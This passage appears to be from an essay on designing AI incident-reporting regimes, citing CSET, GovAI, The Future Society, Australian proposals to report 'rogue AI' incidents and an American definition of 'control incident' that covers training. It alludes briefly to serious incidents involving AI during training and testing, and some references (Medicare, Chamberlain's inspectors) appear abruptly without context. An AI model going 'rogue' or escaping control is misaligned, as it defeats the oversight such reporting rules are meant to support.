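The Forum, GovAI and most of the researchers agree on little except the need to prepare early. The Forum warns that the system will be hard to revise once a major incident forces governments to decide under pressure. Some of the preparation had begun well before 2026. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called for an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) set out a compulsory system for frontier AI, which it compared with nuclear power, aviation and hazardous research in the life sciences. The Future Society (2026) reported on a meeting that included closed sessions about the institutions that serious AI incidents would require.

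Australia's proposed national standards for AI companies already included reporting of "rogue AI" incidents on 18 September, according to *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (cmwlsn, 2026). That was about a day before the Prime Minister's office heard about Medicare, and six days before the public did.

However, rules drafted early can address the wrong failure. The 2025 proposal was for a *post-deployment* regime, which covers models already in use, but the best-known incidents of the following year happened while companies were training and testing their models. If a legislature had passed the proposal in 2025, the resulting system might have been well designed but not applied to Hugging Face. GovAI recommended including training, testing and internal use only after looking at what had gone wrong. Chamberlain also had evidence that most drafters lack,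 because his inspectors had been aboard the ships.

This is an argument for drafting early and correcting the draft after each incident, while changes are still easy to make. The American agencies' definition of a control incident would be a reasonable starting point, since it covers training and does not depend on harm. But the agencies left the severity scale for later. If a legislature copied the definition and also put off setting the threshold, it would have a law whose scope was still to be argued over, as happened with CIRCIA in March 2022.
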